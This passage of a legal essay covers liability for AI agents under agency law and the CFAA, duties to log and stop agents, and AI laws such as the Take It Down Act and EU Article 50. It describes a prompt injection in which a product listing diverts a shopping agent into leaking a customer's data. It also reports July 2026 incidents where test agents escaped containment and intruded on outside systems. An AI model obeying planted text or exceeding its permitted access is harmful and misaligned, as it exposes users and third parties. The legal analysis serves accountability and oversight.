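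The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked, but the reasoning is still hard to fault. It is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's ruling, even though Air Canada had to pay and the company in that case did not. The difference is that Air Canada used the chatbot for its own business, while Comet's users used the Assistant for themselves.

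The idea of limits comes from ordinary agency law, which deals with people who act for others. A principal, the person being represented, is bound by what the agent had authority to do and by what the principal led outsiders to believe the agent could do. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in doing their jobs, but not for what they do on a "frolic" of their own, a term from an 1834 English case. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. The leading American summary of agency law, which Wu quotes, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

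The tool view leaves a user worse off with software than with a human assistant. If a homeowner's assistant used her account to buy a boat, she could argue that he had no authority to buy it. If her AI agent buys the boat, then under the tool view, she bought it. A court could avoid that result by holding that the purchase was not "legally attributable" to her, or that the shop should have known something was wrong. Either way, it would be borrowing the idea of authority from the law of human agents.

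### Agents that leave the errand

The agent in the Ninth Circuit case did more or less what its user asked. If an agent told to compare prices buys something instead, the CFAA probably does not apply. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not exceed his authorized access when he took money to search a database he was allowed to search. A user may likewise enter every part of her own account, so her agent's mistake there is a matter for contract law.

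A worse case is an agent that gets into the part of a shop's system reserved for staff. The CFAA forbids exactly this kind of intrusion, but it is hard to say who committed it. The agent is not a person, the user meant to visit the shop but not to enter that area, and the provider's servers may never have contacted the shop. Wu's test does not help much, because the intrusion served neither the user nor the provider. His presumption would apparently treat the access as the user's unless the shop could connect it to the provider's aims. Victims of an invented libel have a similar problem when a provider denies that the words are its own.

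The longer an agent runs on a single instruction, the weaker the claim that the user is the one acting. The judges noted that the Assistant could not work wholly independently, because it needed the user's direction as well as instructions from Perplexity's servers. Suppose the roofing firm tells an agent on Monday to keep its warehouse stocked and leaves it running for three days. If the agent sends a screenshot every ten seconds, the provider's servers return about 26,000 instructions in that time, while the firm has given one. It is still fair to hold the firm responsible for starting the agent, but it is much harder to say that the provider is only passing on the firm's wishes. A court might find that this is the kind of control the Ninth Circuit left open.

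A long run also complicates warnings. If a supplier emails the firm on Tuesday to withdraw its permission, and the agent reads and files the message, the firm's managers may not know. Liability in *Power Ventures* depended on Power continuing after Facebook told it to stop. A court should treat the firm as warned because it chose to let software handle its email, but the CFAA requires intent, so that result is uncertain in a criminal case.

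An agent can also follow instructions from someone other than its user. A model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page in the same form, and it does not always distinguish them. Someone who controls part of a page can therefore add text that diverts the agent from its task. For example, a seller's product description could cause a visiting agent to send the seller the customer's address and order history.

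The seller is the obvious wrongdoer, and the California statute's ban on causing unauthorised access seems to fit. If the seller is abroad or untraceable, though, the customer will look for someone else to sue. Under the tool view, she performed the act herself, although she only asked for printer paper. The provider can train its model to resist text like the listing's and can require confirmation before the agent sends personal information anywhere. The shop can remove the listing, but Section 230 would probably protect the shop if she sued over the listing's text, since someone else wrote it. The reach test therefore points mainly to the provider, but the ruling on "access" leaves the provider out. A negligence or product claim that treats a weak safeguard as a design defect would suit this case better than a hacking statute.

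### The July 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Techdirt, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also intruded on outside systems. Anthropic had told the models in some of its instructions that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error made this untrue.

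Neither company could argue, as Perplexity did, that a customer was the one who accessed the system, because each had built the model, set the task and run the test. The obstacle to a CFAA claim is intent, since nobody at either company decided to enter the other systems. Techdirt reports that violations are generally considered unlikely for this reason, and that one former litigator has doubts about criminal charges. Prosecutors might have an easier case after an attack on critical infrastructure.

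People have compared the incidents to the Morris worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet after Robert Morris released it in 1988. Morris did not intend the damage, but the courts upheld his conviction because he intended his program to enter other people's computers. The laboratories, by contrast, had apparently tried to contain their agents. That difference is a good reason not to treat their staff as criminals, but it does not justify making the victims bear their own losses, since only the company running a test can check that its containment works.

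Negligence fits better because it does not require a decision to break in. But many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, as they do strict liability claims, and the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding systems is mostly financial. Even so, no laboratory can now argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

### A company with nobody running it

In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a separate legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that AI systems run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. Two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state currently requires corporations to have human directors, even if those directors delegate nearly all the work.

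Personhood would remove one of the puzzles in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. An AIC would be a "legal or other entity", so it could be the person who accesses a computer, even if its software could not. It could also own the shop account, sign the contract and be the defendant, so a homeowner whose order went wrong would know whom to sue.

She might still recover nothing. A company's owners normally aren't liable for its debts, so the people who set up an AIC could give it $1,000 and a risky task and lose only the $1,000. Intent would also remain a problem, because courts usually infer a company's intent from what its human managers knew and wanted. If an AIC had no managers, judges would have to look to the founders or decide that the software's own records count. The proposal would fit the reach test only if the AIC had enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could do, and a human with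 the power and duty to shut it down.

### What overseeing an agent requires

A court can examine a libel by reading it, and it can compare one song with another. To judge an act, the court needs to know which system acted, on whose instructions, and what came before and after. In a purchase through Comet, each party has only part of that information.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
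|---|---|---|
| User | Her request, the browser window if she watches it, and the finished order | This task |
| Perplexity | The screenshots and the instructions it returned | The Assistant, for all users |
| Amazon | Requests from the user's browser, with no sign that an agent is at work | The order or the user's account |

Amazon's complaint about the user-agent string was, in effect, that the law does not require agents to identify themselves. If it did, a site could treat an agent's strange behaviour as a malfunction, and investigators could connect a thousand odd orders to one faulty model. The site would need a credential it could verify, because any software can send any user-agent string.

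Perplexity's objection is also understandable, because Amazon would have blocked an agent that identified itself. Techdirt notes that browsers and privacy tools routinely withhold identifying strings. A duty to identify agents will invite evasion unless sites also face some limit on refusing them, particularly sites that run competing agents. Voluntary arrangements may ease the conflict. Wu points to a standard, built by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, that lets shops sell through AI agents while remaining the seller.

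Agents also need logs that cover the whole sequence of their actions. An agent might look up a homeowner's address, read her calendar and answer a stranger's question about delivery times. Each step is ordinary, but together they could reveal to the stranger when the house will be empty. A log of the final message would not show how the agent came to send it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, but a shopping assistant is unlikely to be one of them.

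Full logs can compromise users' privacy, because screenshots of a shopping account show purchases, addresses and sometimes illnesses. Judge Chesney's order that Perplexity destroy the data its agents had obtained would have protected Amazon, and perhaps its customers' privacy, but could also have erased the best record of what those agents did. A sensible rule would require logs to be kept for a limited period and made available only to the user, or to a court after a complaint.

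Someone must also be liable first for what the agent does. Otherwise the homeowner in the roofing call would have to work out the roles of the firm, the model's provider, the voice supplier and perhaps a company that connected them. Cars are a useful precedent, since a number plate can be traced to a registered owner even when someone else was driving. The business that deploys an agent is the natural choice, as Air Canada was. It could pay the homeowner and then recover the money from the provider if the fault lay in the model. A consumer using a shopping assistant has less money and less control, so the provider would be a better first choice in that case.

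Accountability after the fact is not enough when an agent acts faster than people complain. A faulty agent that placed a mistaken $200 order every five minutes over a two-day weekend would place 576 orders worth $115,200 by Monday. A limit of $1,000 a day would reduce the loss to $2,000. A rule that applies only after notice, like the one proposed for chatbots that repeat a libel, would come too late here unless someone was there to read the notice.

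The duty to stop an agent should therefore begin before anything goes wrong, and each party should bear it for the part it controls. The roofing firm can set spending limits and make sure someone receives alerts at the weekend. The provider can pause one customer's agent, or every customer's agent if the same fault appears in many places, and it should have to act when a shop reports a fault. The shop can hold an order for 576 deliveries to the same address and call the homeowner.

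## Reading old words broadly or writing new ones

A legislature that wanted AI agents to identify themselves would first have to define "AI agent." Judges who apply an old word such as "publication" avoid that difficulty, but the word may not cover the harm in the case. Since the early years of the web, lawyers have argued about which problem is worse.

### The law of the horse

The best-known argument for relying on general rules is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), by Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the Seventh Circuit. Many lawsuits concern horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But a student who read every case about kicks would not learn the law of injuries well. Easterbrook thought a special law of the internet would be just as shallow. He expected whatever he knew about computer networks to be out of date within five years, if not five months,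 and noted that courts had not even settled how much researchers may photocopy. "Error in legislation is common", he wrote, especially when technology is changing fast.

He thought lawmakers should clarify unclear rules and create property rights where none existed, so that people could bargain over them. A right in one's own voice, like the one in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, might satisfy him.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes lawmakers reacting with alarm to one invention after another, from the printing press to the elevator, and passing special statutes that "rarely age well". The technology changes, but the statute is hard to repeal. Legislators also know too little about a fast-moving industry to write good rules for it, and its largest companies have the most influence over the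 rules.

Dickinson prefers doctrines that judges developed long before AI. One is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court presumes carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a judge let the plaintiffs continue even though their expert could not identify a specific software bug. Dickinson also cites a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines that do the same task.

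These doctrines might help the homeowner who fell through her skylight. But *res ipsa loquitur* would probably not have helped Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, because chatbots invent facts even when their developers are careful.

Gradual adaptation also works better for some words than for others. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, observe that judges and juries are defining responsible AI use case by case. This works with a standard such as "reasonable care", which a jury can apply to any new machine. A noun in a statute is less flexible. Easterbrook's own court, for example, held that a text message is not a "telephone call". Congress has to fill any gap that reading leaves.

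### What an analogy leaves out

The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), arguing that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, prices and the physical environment. Online, software takes the place of the physical environment. Old laws often depend on some feature of the physical environment without mentioning it. A shopkeeper can obey a ban on selling pornography to children because they can see which customers are children, but a website's operator cannot see its visitors. Lawmakers can change the rule or push software designers to supply the missing feature.

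Generative AI has removed conditions that older laws depended on, such as the cost of imitating a famous singer. Laws against sharing intimate photographs also assumed that someone had taken the photographs.

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) accept that lawyers need analogies but warn that a poor one can do lasting damage. Treaties from the 1930s treated submarines like surface warships, requiring them to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines have no room to take people aboard, so navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it still technically binds the countries that agreed to it.

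A court can also miss a similarity that matters. One law let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas, and in 1916 a federal court in Montana decided that it did not cover a car. Crootof and Ard would ask which features matter given the rule's aim, and if the aim was to keep liquor out, the difference between a car and a wagon did not matter.

They do not assume that a new law will do better. A town could ban AK-47s from its park, or all guns, or all weapons, or any activity that might hurt someone. Each version is broader and less likely to become obsolete than the one before, but also less clear, and under the broadest, nobody would know whether they could play cricket.

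Both sides also make an argument about political power. Dickinson fears that big companies will shape any new rules to suit themselves. Crootof and Ard point out that if lawmakers wait, the people harmed must organise to get a rule, while the companies that profit need do nothing. Dickinson's worry is more serious for technical standards that few outside the industry understand, while Crootof and Ard's is more serious when victims are scattered and reluctant to come forward, as victims of forged nude pictures often are.

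### Forged intimate images

Most US states had laws against sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent before AI image generators became common. Legislators wrote them mainly for people who shared real photographs of a former partner, and the laws often covered only images of the victim's own body that she had expected to stay private. A synthetic nude may combine a real woman's face with a generated body, so someone who shared it could argue that the law did not apply. Virginia closed this gap in 2019, and other states followed.

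General law offered victims of forged nudes only partial help. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, which is hard to find in a picture that its maker labels as fake. Dickinson argues, probably correctly, that consumer protection law already covers deceptive website designs, but a forged nude need not trick anyone into buying anything. The victim could sue the maker for causing emotional distress if she could identify him, but Section 230 usually protected the website that hosted the picture. Dickinson can fairly reply that Section 230 is itself a statute for one technology, and he cites it as an example of what goes wrong when lawmakers abandon general rules.

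Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, note that its criminal ban covers both authentic and synthetic images. The Act calls a synthetic image a "digital forgery" and defines it as an intimate picture of an identifiable person made or altered with AI, other software or any other technological means. A reasonable person looking at the whole picture must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one.

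To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that he knowingly published it online without the person's consent and that he intended or caused harm. The person must not have voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and the picture must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor, for whom the Act has a separate test. For a real photograph of an adult, instead of proving lack of consent, prosecutors must prove that the publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when it was taken or obtained. Congress replaced that element for forgeries because a forgery does not record a private moment.

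The definition is not limited to AI, so it would also cover a forgery made by hand in Photoshop. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends updating general laws for new harms without singling out one technology. But the realism requirement leaves a gap. A crude fake can humiliate a schoolgirl if her classmates recognise her, and someone who prints "AI" across a forgery may argue that nobody could mistake it for a photograph.

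The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove a reported image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual. The procedure is simple enough for victims to use without a lawyer, but it could cause platforms to remove lawful pictures, because they risk a penalty for leaving an image up and little for taking it down.

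The words "identical copies" work well for a photograph that people pass from site to site. They are much less useful against a generator that can produce 50 slightly different pictures of the same woman in a few minutes, because she may have to find and report each one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. In September its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. An FTC warning letter to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as a separate violation, ignoring 50 would cost a platform up to about $2.65 million. Most of the FTC's publicised work so far appears to have been sending letters and collecting complaints.

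Prosecutors have been more active. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published forged nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays doubts raised in another report about some of the cases in which prosecutors had used the Act. Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reported in September that James Strahler had received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum sentences are short, so his other crimes probably account for most of that term.

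The Constitution limits lawmakers' power to ban synthetic images. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children, largely because making the images involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the injury. Congress later extended the federal ban to images that only appeared to show a minor, including wholly computer-generated ones, and the Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that such an image records no crime and that making it creates no victim. He also held that the risk the government raised, that offenders might use virtual images to entice children, did not justify banning otherwise lawful speech. Obscenity law can still apply to such images. The Court did not rule on a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children. It said those altered pictures were closer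 to the images states could ban because they affect real children's interests. The digital forgery offence relies on a similar distinction, since it protects only identifiable people.

The offence of publishing a forgery does not clearly apply to a company whose software makes one for a single user. Minnesota has therefore tried to ban nudification technology itself, and xAI, Grok's maker, has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Banning the tool targets the company, which is best able to prevent the harm, but the same image editor may have many lawful uses.

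### Definitions written for AI

Some newer laws and bills regulate AI or a type of AI product rather than a particular harm. Their definitions should not cover ordinary uses, such as an email program suggesting "delay" after someone types "Sorry for the", or the roofing firm using an AI tool to brighten a photograph of a finished roof.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Suggested word | Brightened photograph |
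|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Probably exempt from marking | Probably exempt from marking |
| California and New York companion-chatbot laws | In force | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not passed | Covered, but liability requires harm | Covered, but liability requires harm |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Covered if a platform's own generative tool suggests it | Covered if a platform's own generative tool edits it |

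Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, sound and pictures in a form that software can detect. A business that uses AI to make a "deep fake" must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of generators already on the market.

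The marking duty does not apply to tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, so it does not cover the email program or the brightened photograph. But if the roofing firm used the same tool to remove a crack from the roof, the edit would change only a few pixels but mislead a customer about the firm's work. The firm would probably have to disclose the edit, because the Act's definition of a deep fake covers existing objects and places as well as people, if the result would falsely appear authentic.

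That definition sensibly depends on the effect on the viewer, but it is broad. A hotel that uses AI to tidy the beds in a photograph might have to label it, and people may stop noticing labels if they appear on trivial edits. Article 50 also misses some serious deception. An employee who removes the crack by hand has no duty under it, although consumer law may still apply. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from the duty to disclose deep fakes, so a man who posts a fake video of his neighbour need not label it.

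New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. New York and California require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users in specified circumstances that they are talking to software. California also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

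California defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could include almost any general chatbot that remembers its users. A language tutoring chatbot that asks about a learner's weekend might need a suicide prevention procedure, though this would not be a great burden. New York covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained relationship and have certain features, including asking unprompted questions about emotions. A companion chatbot that waits for the user to raise the subject might not be covered. New York also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for research or efficiency. That exemption is risky because people's use of a chatbot can change. Adam Raine, for example, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents. California's broader wording is the better choice for a duty that is a small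 burden on companies and may save a life.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law, so OpenAI could no longer defend itself by calling ChatGPT a service. The bill's definition of AI includes software that makes predictions with statistical models, which would cover an email program that suggests words and probably many spreadsheets. The FCC's proposed definition of an AI-generated call is similarly broad. But a broad definition causes fewer problems in a liability law than in a labelling law. The email program's maker would be liable only if a defect caused harm, whereas a labelling law could require it to label every suggested word. The bill would not settle whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment. It will lapse if it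 does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

A more serious problem with the bill that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023 to exclude AI from Section 230 is that platforms could have lost the defence even when their AI added nothing harmful. The bill would have removed it when the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. If a user wrote a libellous post about Hale Roofing and the platform's writing tool suggested the word "delay", the platform could lose its protection for the entire libel. The same could happen if the platform's AI editor brightened a photograph that a user posted to harass someone. Yet the bill would not have affected a recommendation algorithm that spread the post to a million people without generating anything.

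The Ninth Circuit's material contribution test handles these examples better, because it depends on whether the service helped make the content unlawful. The bill would have given chatbot companies clearer notice, but Congress could do the same without defining generative AI, by stating that a service is responsible for unlawful content its own software adds. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress. A later bipartisan bill would repeal Section 230 entirely, which would remove the need for a definition but also end the protection for ordinary message boards.

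Lawmakers can also make a bad definition easier to correct. Crootof and Ard mention sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and the US copyright rules on breaking digital locks, under which officials consider new exemptions every three years. Either would partly answer Dickinson's objection that outdated statutes are hard to repeal. A sunset clause suits a labelling rule, where a mistake mostly wastes money and attention. It is a poor choice for the ban on forged intimate images, because a deadlocked Congress could let the protection expire without voting to end it.
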